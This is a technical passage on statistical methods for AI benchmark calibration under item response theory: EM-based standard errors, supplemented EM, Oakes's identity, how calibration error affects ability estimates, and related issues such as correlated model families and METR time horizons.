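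Information about an individual task can change more. If abilities are known and a task has difficulty 2 and discrimination 2, each system from a normal population supplies an average of 0.19 units of information about the task's difficulty. In the two-cluster population, the average is 0.22 because a fifth of the systems are exactly at that difficulty. In the mirror-image population, with 80% at 0.5 and 20% at −2, it is 0.14. An analyst who assumed normality there would calculate a standard error about 12% too small.

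The assumed distribution affects ability estimates for individual systems most when the test is short. With a normal prior, the system with three results has a posterior mean of 0.32 and a standard deviation of 0.80. In the first two-cluster population, the same results give a 77% chance that its ability is −0.5 and a 23% chance that it is 2, and no system has an ability near 0.32. On the 100-task test, the clusters are about ten standard errors apart, so the results would almost always identify the system's cluster under either assumption.

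Bock and Aitkin proposed estimating the ability distribution from the data, which avoids assuming its shape but requires many systems. With 48 systems and thousands of tasks, each posterior is so narrow that the estimated distribution becomes little more than one spike per system. The marginal fit is then close to a joint fit, and the distribution between the spikes can't be estimated reliably from the data.

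## Supplemented EM and other ways to get standard errors

The EM algorithm estimates difficulties, discriminations and the ability distribution, but not their standard errors. For a large data set, the variance of these estimates is approximately the inverse of the observed-data information at the maximum of the marginal likelihood. EM finds that maximum without calculating the information. Several methods recover it afterwards, and the best known uses the speed at which EM converged.

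The resulting standard errors apply to the task and population parameters. The standard error of a single system's ability is calculated from that system's own results.

### EM's convergence rate

Each round of EM turns the current parameter value $\psi$ into a new one, $M(\psi)$. The maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\psi$ is a fixed point, so $M(\hat\psi)=\hat\psi$. The derivative of $M$ at $\hat\psi$, written $DM$, is the factor by which each round multiplies a small deviation from $\hat\psi$.

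To find $DM$, write the function that EM maximizes as

$$Q(\psi'\mid\psi)=E[\log p(x,z;\psi')\mid x;\psi].$$

The old value $\psi$ determines the probabilities of the unseen data $z$, and the maximization step chooses the new value $\psi'$ at which the derivative of $Q$ is zero. That derivative is the conditional average of the complete-data score. Suppose the old value is $\hat\psi+\delta$, for a small $\delta$. The shift changes the probabilities of the unseen data, which raises the average score by $I_m\delta$, where $I_m$ is the missing information in Louis's identity. The average score falls by $I_c$ for each unit that $\psi'$ rises, so the maximization step moves $\psi'$ by $I_m\delta/I_c$ to bring it back to zero. Hence

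$$DM=\frac{I_m}{I_c},$$

which is the fraction of missing information.

Dempster and colleagues proved the general result and illustrated it with genetic data on 197 animals in four categories. The complete data would split the largest category, of 125 animals, into two. For each round, the table gives the estimate's starting distance from its final value, 0.6268, and the factor by which the round multiplied that distance.

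| Round | Distance at start | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1268 | 0.1465 |
| 2 | 0.0186 | 0.1346 |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 0.1330 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 0.1328 |

Calculating the two kinds of information directly also gives a missing fraction of 0.1328. The complete-data information is 435, so the standard error would be 0.048 with no missing data. Dividing the variance by $1-0.1328$ raises the standard error to 0.051.

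### The supplemented EM algorithm

Xiao-Li Meng and Donald Rubin turned this relationship into a general method, supplemented EM, in *Using EM to Obtain Asymptotic Variance-Covariance Matrices* (1991). For one parameter, the analyst moves the estimate slightly, runs one more round of EM and measures what fraction of the shift remains. That fraction is $DM$, and the variance is $1/I_c$ divided by $1-DM$.

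Supplemented EM can be checked on the mean ability of 100 systems, because a direct formula also gives the variance of the estimated mean. With a known ability variance of 1 and an error variance of 1.79 (a standard error of 1.34), the missing fraction is 0.641. If the ability estimates average 2, EM converges to a mean of 2. Suppose it starts from a mean of 1. The expected ability of each system is 0.641 times the assumed mean plus 0.359 times the system's own estimate, so the new mean is 1.359. The distance from the converged value has shrunk from 1 to 0.641, which is the missing fraction. If the abilities were observed directly, the variance of the mean would be $1/100$, or 0.010. Supplemented EM gives $0.010/0.359=0.0279$, and the direct formula gives $(1+1.79)/100=0.0279$.

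With several parameters, $DM$ is a matrix. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in parameter $j$ after one round, per unit of displacement in parameter $i$.

1. Run EM to convergence, save the parameter values from each round, and calculate the complete-data information matrix $I_c$ at the final estimates.
2. Set every parameter to its final estimate except parameter $i$, which takes its value from an earlier round.
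3. Run one round of EM. Divide each parameter's distance from its final estimate by the displacement of parameter $i$. The results form row $i$ of $DM$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every parameter.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with values from later rounds until the matrix stops changing.
6. Calculate the variance matrix, where $\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity matrix:

$$V=I_c^{-1}(\mathrm{Id}-DM)^{-1}.$$

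Cai and Lee (2009), in *Covariance Structure Model Fit Testing Under Missing Data*, work through an artificial example with ten pairs of numbers, two lacking the first number and another two lacking the second. EM estimates two means, two variances and a covariance. Its estimate of the first mean was 0.520 after the first round and 0.266 at the end. Restarting from 0.520, with the other parameters at their final estimates, gives 0.317 after one round. About 20% of the distance from the final estimate remains, so the first entry of $DM$ is 0.200.

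Dividing the estimated variances by ten, as if no numbers were missing, and taking square roots gives standard errors of 4.30 and 2.63 for the two means. The full correction for the missing numbers raises them to about 4.52 and 2.78. Nine complete pairs would give roughly the same standard errors, although each variable has only eight observed numbers. The variables are correlated, so an observed value of one helps to predict a missing value of the other.

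### Standard errors for task parameters

Cai (2007), in *SEM of another flavour*, applied supplemented EM to item response models. The information matrix for the task parameters gives their standard errors. Some tests of fit also need this matrix, including those that compare observed and predicted results for single tasks and pairs of tasks because there are too many full patterns of results to compare.

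The complete-data information $I_c$ is easy to calculate. EM already fits each task separately, so $I_c$ has one two-by-two block per task and zeros elsewhere. Calculating $DM$ takes more work. A two-parameter response model for 100 tasks has 200 parameters, so each pass through steps 2 to 4 takes 200 rounds of EM.

Because the abilities are unobserved, the errors in the tasks' estimated difficulties are correlated. Suppose the evaluator uses the one-parameter version, fixes the ability distribution as standard normal, and estimates all the difficulties of the 100-task test. If the evaluator knew 99 of the difficulties, about 1% of the information about the remaining one would be missing. Far more is missing for a common shift in all the difficulties. If the abilities were known, each system would supply about 16 units of information about the shift, the average for the whole test. From results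 alone, it can supply at most 1 unit, because a common rise in difficulty looks the same as a lower average ability. The missing fraction for the shift is roughly $16/17$, or 0.94.

In general this fraction is about $S/(1+S)$, where $S$ is the average information the test gives about one system's ability. EM therefore slows down as the test gets longer. With 100 tasks, EM takes about 38 rounds to cut an error in the common shift tenfold. With 5,000 tasks in the same mix, $S$ is about 800 and EM takes about 1,800 rounds to do the same.

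With $N$ systems, the missing abilities add about $1/N$ to the variance of every difficulty estimate and to the covariance of every pair. For the 48 systems in the MMLU-Pro matrix, this raises the standard error for a task of difficulty 0 from 0.32 to 0.35. All the difficulty estimates share an error with a standard deviation of 0.14, because the average ability of the 48 systems differs by chance from the population mean. This shared error cancels when two tasks' difficulties are compared.

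### Oakes's identity

Oakes (1999), in *Direct calculation of the information matrix via the EM*, gave a formula that needs neither the history of the EM run nor further maximization steps. The observed-data score is the derivative of $Q(\psi'\mid\psi)$ with respect to $\psi'$, evaluated at $\psi'=\psi$. Differentiating it once more produces two terms, because $\psi$ enters $Q$ in two places:

$$\frac{d^2}{d\psi^2}\log p(x;\psi)=\left[\frac{\partial^2Q}{\partial\psi'^2}+\frac{\partial^2Q}{\partial\psi'\,\partial\psi}\right]_{\psi'=\psi}.$$

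At the maximum-likelihood estimate, the first term is $-I_c$ and the second is $I_m$. The analyst finds the second term by shifting one parameter slightly in the expectation step, keeping the original parameter values in the derivative, and measuring how much the derivative changes.

In the example of 100 systems, raising the assumed mean by 0.01 raises each expected ability by 0.00641. The derivative of $Q$ is the sum over systems of expected ability minus $\psi'$, so it rises by 0.641. Dividing by 0.01 gives missing information of 64.1. Subtracting this from the complete-data information of 100 gives observed information of 35.9, whose inverse is again 0.0279.

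For a response model with 200 parameters, this takes 200 expectation steps and no regressions. Chalmers (2018) developed an efficient numerical version in *Numerical approximation of the observed information matrix with Oakes' identity* and tested it in simulations with a multi-parameter item response model. *A note on the application of the Oakes' identity* (2012) also applies the identity to hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state can change between observations.

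### Other estimators of the variance

Numerical differentiation can also start from the log-likelihood itself, but a model with 200 parameters has 20,100 distinct second derivatives. Differentiating the score takes less computation, because each small shift in one parameter gives a whole row of the matrix of second derivatives. In *Standard errors for EM estimation*, Jamshidian and Jennrich compared this approach with methods that differentiate the EM step, and found algorithms that were much simpler and more accurate than supplemented EM.

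In *Method for Computation of the Fisher Information Matrix in the Expectation–Maximization Algorithm* (2016), Lingyao Meng instead shifts all the parameters at once in random directions. Each estimate takes two evaluations of the score, regardless of the number of parameters, but is very noisy. Averaging over many simulated data sets gives the expected information, whereas supplemented EM and Oakes's identity give the information in the data at hand. Meng cites work showing that, under reasonable conditions, the inverse of the expected information estimates the variance with a smaller mean squared error.

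The cross-product method avoids second derivatives altogether. For each system, the analyst calculates the score vector $S_i$ of its row of results, then adds up the products:

$$B=\sum_{i=1}^{N}S_iS_i^{\mathsf T}.$$

Since Fisher information is the variance of the score, $B$ estimates the information matrix if the response model is correct. *Computing an empirical Fisher information matrix estimate in latent variable models* develops this idea for models with unseen variables. The method suits human tests with thousands of examinees, but $B$ has no inverse when there are more parameters than systems. This is the case for the two-parameter version for MMLU-Pro, which has 24,514 task parameters and results from only 48 systems.

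The sandwich estimator combines the cross-product with the observed-data information matrix $A$:

$$V=A^{-1}BA^{-1}.$$

If the response model is correct, $A$ and $B$ are nearly equal and $V$ reduces to the usual inverse. They differ if the model assumes the wrong variability for the results, and the sandwich then corrects the standard error. Suppose the 100 ability estimates in the earlier example have a variance of 4 instead of the assumed 2.79. Then $A$ is 35.9, $B$ is about 51.5, and the sandwich gives the mean a variance of 0.040, which is the correct value ($4/100$). Supplemented EM still gives 0.0279.

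The sandwich corrects the variance but not the estimate, which may converge to the wrong value. It also needs many independent systems. With 48 systems, $B$ has rank at most 48, so the sandwich assigns zero variance to many combinations of 200 parameters. If results are dependent, $B$ may need to add up scores within groups before multiplying them.

### Accuracy and speed on item response models

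Simulations with four item response models show large practical differences between these methods. The smallest model had five two-parameter tasks and 1,000 examinees. The second had 15 tasks with guessing and 250 examinees, and the third had 20 tasks with three possible outcomes and 2,000 examinees. The fourth had several abilities per examinee and two groups of 1,000. For each model, the variances of the estimates across 500 simulated data sets served as the true values for checking the calculated variances.

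The original version of supplemented EM failed to converge on many data sets, and so did a refinement that searches only the later EM iterations, where the values are closer to the solution. A more thorough redesign worked better, but Oakes's method was at least as accurate and as fast as every version. Only the complete-data information was quicker to calculate, but it gives standard errors that are too small.

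On real data, Oakes's method was much faster than direct differentiation. It took 0.17 seconds for a response model with 73 parameters, using 2,981 American students' answers to 35 mathematics questions. Differentiating the log-likelihood repeatedly, with extrapolation to improve precision, took 20.08 seconds.

These results make Oakes's method the better default for ordinary calibrations. However, all the tests had many more examinees than tasks, the reverse of most AI benchmark data. They show which method calculates the curvature best, but not whether the curvature gives a good estimate of the variance with only 48 systems.

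The same caution applies to response models with several abilities. Chen and Wang (2021), in *Using EM Algorithm for Finite Mixtures and Reformed Supplemented EM*, adapted supplemented EM to such models for cases where the analyst also estimates the weights of the ability grid. In their simulations, the standard errors of the task parameters and grid weights were accurate with relatively large samples, such as 2,000 examinees. Qu and colleagues collected 2,211 systems, which would be enough by that standard, but the SWE-bench Verified matrix has only 134.

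### Tolerances and unstable matrices

Supplemented EM depends on small differences between nearly equal numbers, so the analyst has to run EM much closer to convergence than the estimates alone require. The displacement also has to be the right size. In the animal example, the first round's displacement is too large and gives 0.1465 instead of 0.1328. By the eighth round the displacement is about 0.0000001, and rounding has removed most of the digits, so dividing the printed values gives 0.1346.

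Meng and Rubin suggested stopping when no entry of $DM$ changes by more than the square root of EM's own tolerance. With an EM tolerance of one in a million, this rule accepts changes of 0.001, which can be too loose for the 100-task test. A typical entry of $DM$ is about 0.009 there, but the entries combine to give the missing fraction of 0.94 for the common shift. An error of 0.0006 in every entry would raise that fraction to 1, where $\mathrm{Id}-DM$ has no inverse, and a slightly larger error would give a negative variance.

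Slow convergence makes the problem worse. For the common shift, the remaining error is about $S$ times the latest change, or 800 times on a test of 5,000 tasks. An analyst who stops when the difficulties change by 0.0001 could leave every difficulty off by 0.08. *A modified expectation–maximization algorithm for accelerated item response theory model estimation* (Feng and Cai, 2026) addresses this slowness for large data sets. But accelerated EM doesn't produce the ordinary sequence of values that supplemented EM uses for its displacements, so the analyst may need to run some rounds of ordinary EM as well.

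A variance matrix must be symmetric, but nothing in the calculation forces the computed $V$ to be, so asymmetry is a useful warning of an error. Van Dyk, Meng and Rubin (1995), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation via the ECM Algorithm*, found an error in a published formula because of such asymmetry. They had used the formula to fit a correlation whose true value was 0.5. Their algorithm converged normally to 0.200, but the variance matrix was clearly asymmetric. With the formula corrected, the estimate was 0.482. As a rule of thumb, they expect the matrix to be symmetric to about half as many digits as the estimates are precise. Averaging $V$ with its transpose would hide any asymmetry.

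The eigenvalues of $DM$, which are the missing fractions for different combinations of parameters, provide another check. Dempster and colleagues explain that an eigenvalue above 1 means EM has stopped at a saddle point, where the likelihood still rises in some direction. An eigenvalue of exactly 1 indicates a ridge, along which different parameter values fit equally well. A ridge appears if the analyst estimates the mean of the ability distribution and every difficulty without fixing the zero of the scale, and those parameters then have no finite standard error under any algorithm.

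Supplemented EM can also fail when a parameter has no missing information. EM then reaches that parameter's final value in a single round, so there is no difference between the saved values and the final value to divide by. Van Dyk and colleagues describe a version that separates such parameters from the rest.

### Priors and errors in the response model

With priors on the task parameters, EM finds the peak of the posterior instead of the likelihood, and the prior adds to the complete-data information. *The Bayesian Expectation-Maximization-Maximization for the 3PLM*, which applies supplemented EM to a response model with guessing, notes that the resulting information matrix has both a likelihood and a prior component. The inverse of this matrix approximates the posterior variance, which differs from the variance of the estimate over repeated samples.

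Suppose the evaluator in the example of 100 systems puts a normal prior with standard deviation 0.1 on the population mean. The prior adds 100 units of information, so $DM$ falls from 0.641 to 0.32 and EM converges faster. The posterior standard deviation is 0.086, compared with a standard error of 0.167 without the prior. Over repeated samples, the estimate would have a standard deviation of 0.044, because the prior pulls it toward a fixed value. Combining the new $DM$ with a complete-data variance that omits the prior gives 0.121, which is not a meaningful standard error.

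A variance matrix can pass all the numerical checks even when the response model is wrong. For example, when the ability grid is too coarse, $DM$ can be close to zero. EM then appears to converge quickly, and the variance matrix is symmetric but far too small. If two tasks are near-copies, the response model still counts their results as independent evidence. Supplemented EM, Oakes's identity and direct differentiation all give the curvature of the same response model's likelihood, so their agreement is not evidence that the standard errors are right.

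## How errors in task calibration carry over to ability estimates

The information formula for a test treats each task's difficulty and discrimination as exact, but in practice both are estimates from an earlier calibration. Errors in these estimates shift the ability estimate, and the usual standard error, $1/\sqrt{I(\theta)}$, does not account for this shift.

### The corrected variance

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the ability at which $\sum a_j[x_j-P_j(\theta)]$ equals zero. If calibration makes a task look harder than it is, the predicted chance of a pass is too low, and the ability estimate has to rise to restore the balance. Differentiating the equation, and averaging over the possible results, gives the size of the shift:

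$$\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial b_j}=\frac{a_j^2P_j(1-P_j)}{I(\theta)},\qquad \frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial a_j}=-\frac{a_jP_j(1-P_j)\,(\theta-b_j)}{I(\theta)}.$$

The first expression is the task's share of the test information. The shares add up to 1, so if every difficulty is 0.1 too high, the ability estimate is also 0.1 too high. The second expression contains the distance between ability and difficulty, so overestimating a task's discrimination moves the ability estimate toward that task's difficulty, with no effect when ability equals difficulty.

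Let $c$ be the vector of these derivatives and $V$ the covariance matrix of the task parameters, which supplemented EM or Oakes's identity supplies. If the system was not part of the calibration, chance in its own results is independent of the calibration errors, so the two variances add:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{I(\theta)}+c^{\mathsf T}Vc.$$

Cheng and Yuan (2010) derive this correction in *The Impact of Fallible Item Parameter Estimates on Latent Trait Recovery*. They note that when the same results are used for both calibration and ability estimation, a third term is needed for the covariance between the two kinds of error. AI response matrices are normally used for both.

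### The size of the added term

Suppose every discrimination is known to be 1, and that $N$ systems of known ability calibrate the tasks. If their ability equals that of the system under test, each difficulty estimate has variance $1/[NP_j(1-P_j)]$. The added term is then

$$\sum_j\left[\frac{P_j(1-P_j)}{I(\theta)}\right]^2\frac{1}{NP_j(1-P_j)}=\frac{1}{N\,I(\theta)}.$$

Calibration therefore increases the variance of the ability estimate by a fraction $1/N$, regardless of the number of tasks. A longer test has more errors in its difficulty estimates, but each one affects the ability estimate less. With $N = 48$ systems, as in the MMLU-Pro matrix, the variance rises by 2% and the standard error by 1%.

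Also estimating the discriminations changes this result for strong systems. The table gives the percentage that calibration error adds to the variance of ability estimates from the 100-task test. The calibration uses 48 systems whose abilities are known and follow a standard normal distribution.

| Ability of the tested system | Added, discriminations known | Added, discriminations estimated |
|---|---|---|
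| 0 | 2% | 3% |
| 2 | 3% | 12% |
| 4 | 1% | 22% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 9% |

Calibrating a task amounts to fitting a straight line to the log-odds of a pass as a function of ability. The calibrating systems fix the line well in the range of their own abilities, but only about three systems in 100,000 from a standard normal population have an ability above 4. Beyond the data, the evaluator relies on the slope, and the effect of an error in the slope grows with distance from the data. At ability 4, calibration error raises the smallest possible standard error from 0.53 to 0.59. The variance it adds grows from 0.06 at ability 4 to 0.16 at ability 6. The percentage increase in the standard error is smaller at ability 6 only because the variance from chance in the system's own results grows even faster.

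The last column probably understates the problem, because the correction assumes small errors, and with 48 systems the standard error of a discrimination estimate is roughly 0.4 to 0.5 when the true value is 1.

In practice the abilities of the calibrating systems are unknown too, which gives the difficulties a shared error of 0.14 with 48 systems. This error passes to the ability estimate in full because the shares add up to 1, and it raises the standard error at ability 0 from 0.24 to 0.28. On a 5,000-task test with the same mix of tasks, the total would still be about 0.15, although chance in the results contributes only 0.034. The shared error affects a system's estimated position relative to the population mean, but it cancels when the evaluator compares two systems on the same tasks. The unit of the scale also has a shared error. The standard deviation of 48 abilities drawn from a normal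 population varies by about 10% from one draw to the next, which stretches or shrinks every difference on the scale without changing the order of the systems.

### Simulations of the correction

Cheng and Yuan tested their correction with 40 retired tasks from a national mathematics test. They simulated calibrations on 2,000 and on 200 examinees, then estimated the abilities of 200 new examinees at each of nine ability levels. The table compares the actual spread of those estimates with the average standard errors from the usual and corrected formulas.

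| Ability | Calibrated on | Actual spread | Usual | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2,000 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| −2 | 200 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 2,000 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 200 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 200 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

The usual formula works well in the middle of the ability range, but at ability 2 it gives only about two-thirds of the actual spread. The corrected formula comes much closer. Cheng and Yuan conclude that evaluators should use the correction for very strong and very weak examinees, and that test makers should publish task parameter estimates together with their variances and covariances.

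However, calibration error can't explain most of the gap at ability 2. Its contribution to the variance is proportional to $1/N$, so it should have been ten times larger with 200 examinees than with 2,000, yet the actual spread was 0.86 in both cases. A more likely cause is the shortage of hard tasks. The hardest of the 40 had a difficulty of only 0.8, so examinees at ability 2 failed few tasks, which makes their estimates far from normally distributed. Cheng and Yuan also gave perfect records an estimate of 4, which widens the spread. The simulation clearly shows that the usual standard error is too small at the extremes, but it is weaker evidence that calibration error is the reason.

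### Multiple imputation

A second method replaces the derivatives with repeated estimation. The analyst draws $M$ sets of task parameters at random from a normal distribution with the calibrated means and covariances, and estimates the ability once with each set. If $W$ is the average of the usual variances and $B$ is the variance of the $M$ estimates around their mean, the total variance is

$$W+\left(1+\frac1M\right)B.$$

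For a system of ability 4 in the example above, $W$ is about 0.28 and $B$ is about 0.06. With 20 draws, the total variance is about 0.35, and the standard error is again 0.59.

Ji Seung Yang, Mark Hansen and Li Cai applied this approach to ability estimates in *Characterizing Sources of Uncertainty in Item Response Theory Scale Scores* (2012). In their simulations, calibration error usually added little uncertainty to the estimates, but it added a substantial amount when the calibration sample was small relative to the number of task parameters, or when the response model included several abilities.

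AI benchmarks are often calibrated on few systems, and a normal distribution may then describe the calibration errors badly. For a task of difficulty 2 and discrimination 1, calibrated on 48 systems, about 2% of draws from that distribution would have a negative discrimination, which would mean that stronger systems are more likely to fail the task. Drawing the logarithm of the discrimination instead avoids negative values.

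### Choosing tasks by their estimated discrimination

Calibration errors do not average out if the evaluator uses the estimates to choose the tasks. A short version of a benchmark usually keeps the tasks with the highest estimated discriminations, because information rises with the square of discrimination. This selection favors tasks whose discriminations the calibration happened to overestimate.

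Suppose 5,000 tasks all have difficulty 0 and a true discrimination of 1, and are calibrated on 200 systems of known ability. Each estimated discrimination has a standard error of about 0.19. The 25 highest estimates average about 1.54, entirely by luck, so the calculated information at ability 0 is 2.4 times the true value. A system of ability 1 that takes these 25 tasks gets an estimate of about 0.65 on average, with a calculated standard error of 0.29. The estimate is biased toward the tasks' difficulty, and its error bar is too narrow to reflect that bias. Choosing more tasks in the same way would narrow the error bar further but leave most of the bias.

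Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this effect by randomly splitting their systems into two halves and fitting the two-parameter response model to each. They took the 25 tasks with the highest discriminations in the first half and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the second. The table gives averages over ten random splits for two sets of harmful requests.

| Benchmark | Kept without priors | Kept with priors |
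|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

The priors were log-normal for each task's discrimination and normal for the intercept of its curve. They hardly changed most task parameters and mainly affected extreme estimates, which small samples easily produce. If every system above some ability level passes a task and every system below it fails, the likelihood keeps rising as the curve becomes steeper, so the discrimination has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate.

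Information depends on the square of discrimination, so the losses are larger than they appear from the percentages. If the second half gives the right average, the first fit without priors overstates the information from a matched AdvBench task by a factor of about 13. With priors, the factor is still 2.2. Calibrating on all the systems should work better than calibrating on either half, since it uses twice the data.

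Selecting tasks can still be worthwhile. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose 25-task tests using three-quarters of the systems and tried them on the rest, so luck in the calibration could not make the tests look better than they were. Compared with random tests of the same length, the error in recovering the full result fell from 0.062 to 0.047 for refusal strictness and from 0.048 to 0.041 for truthfulness, but only from 0.067 to 0.065 for contextual harm. On the combined result for all eight benchmarks, fixed tests of selected tasks did better than random ones up to 50 tasks and worse beyond that.

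### Adding systems or adding tasks

Adding systems reduces errors in the task parameters, while adding tasks reduces errors in ability. Takayama and Shimizu simulated 100 tasks with between 25 and 1,000 systems, and found that errors in difficulty and discrimination fell as one over the square root of the number of systems, at least from 100 systems upward. Halving these errors therefore takes four times as many systems, which is harder to arrange than adding tasks to a benchmark. In simulations of 100 systems with between 25 and 1,000 tasks, errors in ability fell as one over the square root of the number of tasks.

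Enough tasks can make up for independent errors in each task's parameters. The second result doesn't cover errors shared across tasks, because Takayama and Shimizu defined the zero and unit of the ability scale by the simulated systems themselves, which removes those errors. An evaluator who wants to place a system relative to a wider population can't remove them by adding tasks.

The same simulations started with 100 systems whose answers were recorded as passes and failures. Adding 50 systems with known answer probabilities reduced the errors in task parameters slightly more than adding 100 more pass/fail systems. The size of this advantage depends on how noisy the probabilities are, which Takayama and Shimizu set by assumption. The ability estimates of the original 100 systems improved only modestly, which fits the $1/N$ rule, since with 100 calibrating systems the task errors make up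 only a small part of the variance for a typical system.

Takayama and Shimizu then combined two public collections of MMLU results. The Open LLM Leaderboard supplied probabilities, and HELM, Stanford University's evaluation framework, supplied passes and failures. Only 22 of the 6,544 entries appeared in both collections. For those 22, the passes and failures tended to give higher ability estimates than the probabilities did. Converting the probabilities into passes and failures, by taking each system's most probable option as its answer, brought the two sets of estimates much closer. The standard errors that Takayama and Shimizu give for the 22 systems do not cover this systematic difference. They also omit calibration error, because they are calculated with the task parameters held fixed.

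### Systems from the same family

All the formulas above treat the calibrating systems as independent. But many language models share a base model, training data or a developer's methods, and these related models tend to fail the same tasks even after the response model accounts for their abilities. If one lacks a fact, the others probably lack it too. The calibration then counts the same gap many times, which makes a task that depends on that fact look hard.

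Alibaba's Qwen models make up 36 of the 192 systems in the calibration by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. If the results of $m$ related systems on a task have a correlation $\rho$ after controlling for ability, they supply roughly as much information about its difficulty as $m/[1+(m-1)\rho]$ independent systems. The 36 Qwen models would be equivalent to 8 independent systems at a correlation of 0.1 and to about 3 at 0.3.

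The MMLU data show such patterns. Takayama and Shimizu plotted estimated ability against average probability of the correct answer for questions on high-school government and politics. The systems formed several curved bands instead of one, and models derived from Mistral's dominated the upper band. Weighting each question by its discrimination made the bands nearly coincide. As Takayama and Shimizu explain, this follows from the equation that defines the ability estimate, but the model families still succeed on different questions.

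Takayama and Shimizu calculate standard errors for task parameters with a sandwich estimator that allows any dependence among the results of one system but assumes that different systems are independent. They warn that related systems violate this assumption. An analyst could group the results by family, but the effective sample size would then be closer to the number of families than to the much larger number of systems. Grouping also doesn't remove bias. If one family dominates the calibration, its weaknesses make some tasks look too hard, and a system from another family gets too much credit for passing them.

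### Information when difficulty is uncertain

*Laplace-PSN-IRT* examines an extreme case, with 12 systems and 29,309 tasks. It calculates the information from each task twice, once treating the estimated difficulty as exact and once averaging the information over the range of plausible difficulties. The table gives the share of tasks whose information is practically zero (below 0.0001).

| Ability level | Difficulty treated as exact | Averaged over difficulty |
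|---|---|---|
| Weakest system | 70% | 9% |
| 25th percentile | 21% | 0% |
| Median | 44% | 0% |
| 75th percentile | 63% | 0.01% |
| Strongest system | 88% | 7% |

Under the two-parameter response model, a task with discrimination 1 supplies 0.0025 units of information about a system whose ability is six units above the task's difficulty. If the difficulty is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 2, the task may be much closer to the system's ability than it appears, and the information averaged over the possible difficulties is 0.012. An evaluator who treats the difficulty as exact could therefore discard a useful task. However, this average assumes that the evaluator learns the true difficulty along with the result. By the missing-information principle, the result alone supplies less, about 0.0105.

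Tasks chosen using the averaged information reproduced the full set's ranking of the 12 systems better than tasks chosen using the exact information in all eight comparisons with 100 to 1,000 tasks, but worse in both comparisons with 50. Neither version reliably did better than choosing tasks at random. With 1,000 tasks and re-estimated abilities, the rank correlation with the full set was 0.66 for the exact version, 0.91 for the averaged one and 0.99 for random choice. The full ranking came from the same trained network, which makes it easy for almost any large subset to reproduce.

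*Laplace-PSN-IRT* also finds that only 2 of the 66 pairs of systems have an order that is at least 95% certain, which is surprising with so much data. At the median ability, 56% of tasks supply more than 0.0001 units of information. If those tasks supplied even 0.01 units each on average, and the fit used 70% of the results, the standard error would be about 0.1, on a scale where the 12 abilities run from −7.4 to 6.8. The intervals may therefore be wide more because of the approximation to the network's weights than because of a shortage of results.

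The method holds the task parameters fixed when it calculates the intervals for ability, so errors in task calibration do not explain the width of those intervals. It also holds discrimination fixed when it calculates uncertainty in difficulty. Letting discrimination vary too raised the calibration error of the predicted probabilities from about 0.08 to between 0.18 and 0.26. The intervals therefore leave out errors in discrimination, which matter most for the strongest and weakest systems.

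### Estimating everything together

A fully Bayesian fit doesn't need a separate correction for calibration error. Each draw from the joint posterior contains an ability for every system and parameters for every task or benchmark, so the spread of one system's ability across draws already includes that error. To compare two systems, the analyst takes the difference between their abilities within each draw, so that errors they share cancel.

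The Bayesian version of Epoch AI's capabilities index estimates a capability for each system and a difficulty for each benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Barry says one benefit of changing to this version is that systems can be compared directly.

The uncertainty still depends on modelling choices, such as the treatment of perfect scores, which Tim H (2026) discusses in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. A perfect score gives no finite ability estimate, so an analyst may replace it with a slightly lower score. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, replacing it with 99% puts the system 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. An analyst can't choose between these values from the data, and the choice affects the strongest systems most.

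### Uncertain human times

In METR's time horizons, errors in the human completion times are the equivalent of calibration errors. METR averages the times of successful attempts, but some tasks had only a few attempts, and where nobody succeeded METR had to use a rough estimate. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that such estimates are more common for long tasks, which determine the horizons of the strongest systems.

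In ErnestScribbler's analysis, uncertainty in task calibration widened METR's intervals by only 14%. That makes sense if the errors in different tasks are independent, since most of them average out, but an error common to all the tasks would remain. If METR's experts were systematically faster or slower than typical experts by as much as individuals differ, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%.

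The trend is much less sensitive, because a common factor multiplies every horizon equally and leaves their ratios unchanged. The estimated doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend could still be biased if stronger experts attempted the harder tasks, because the recorded times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the times for easy tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR.

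Random errors in human times also cause bias, as METR (2026) acknowledges. Some of the longest recorded times are too high by chance. A strong system that passes those tasks appears to have done harder work than it has, so its estimated 50% horizon is too long. Correcting for this would lower the 50% horizons of frontier systems by about 30%, according to one approach, but METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. The 80% horizons are probably too short and would need to rise by about 20%, with a plausible range from 0 to 50%. Wider intervals around the published estimates would not correct either bias.

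## When tasks are not independent

The information totals so far assume local independence, which real tests can violate. If ten questions share a reading passage, a system that misreads the passage may fail all ten, and the response model counts one mistake as ten pieces of evidence.

Dependence between tasks raises two questions: how much information the results contain about ability if the analyst knows how they depend on each other, and how much the ordinary ability estimate varies if the analyst ignores the dependence. Evaluators mostly need to answer the second question, because few response models include dependence.

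### The variance of an estimate that ignores dependence

The ordinary estimate $\hat\theta$ is the ability at which the score is zero. Near the true ability, the score falls by about $I(\theta)$ for each unit of ability, where $I(\theta)$ is the information calculated under local independence. The error $\hat\theta-\theta$ is therefore about $S(\theta)/I(\theta)$, and

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{\operatorname{Var}[S(\theta)]}{I(\theta)^2}.$$

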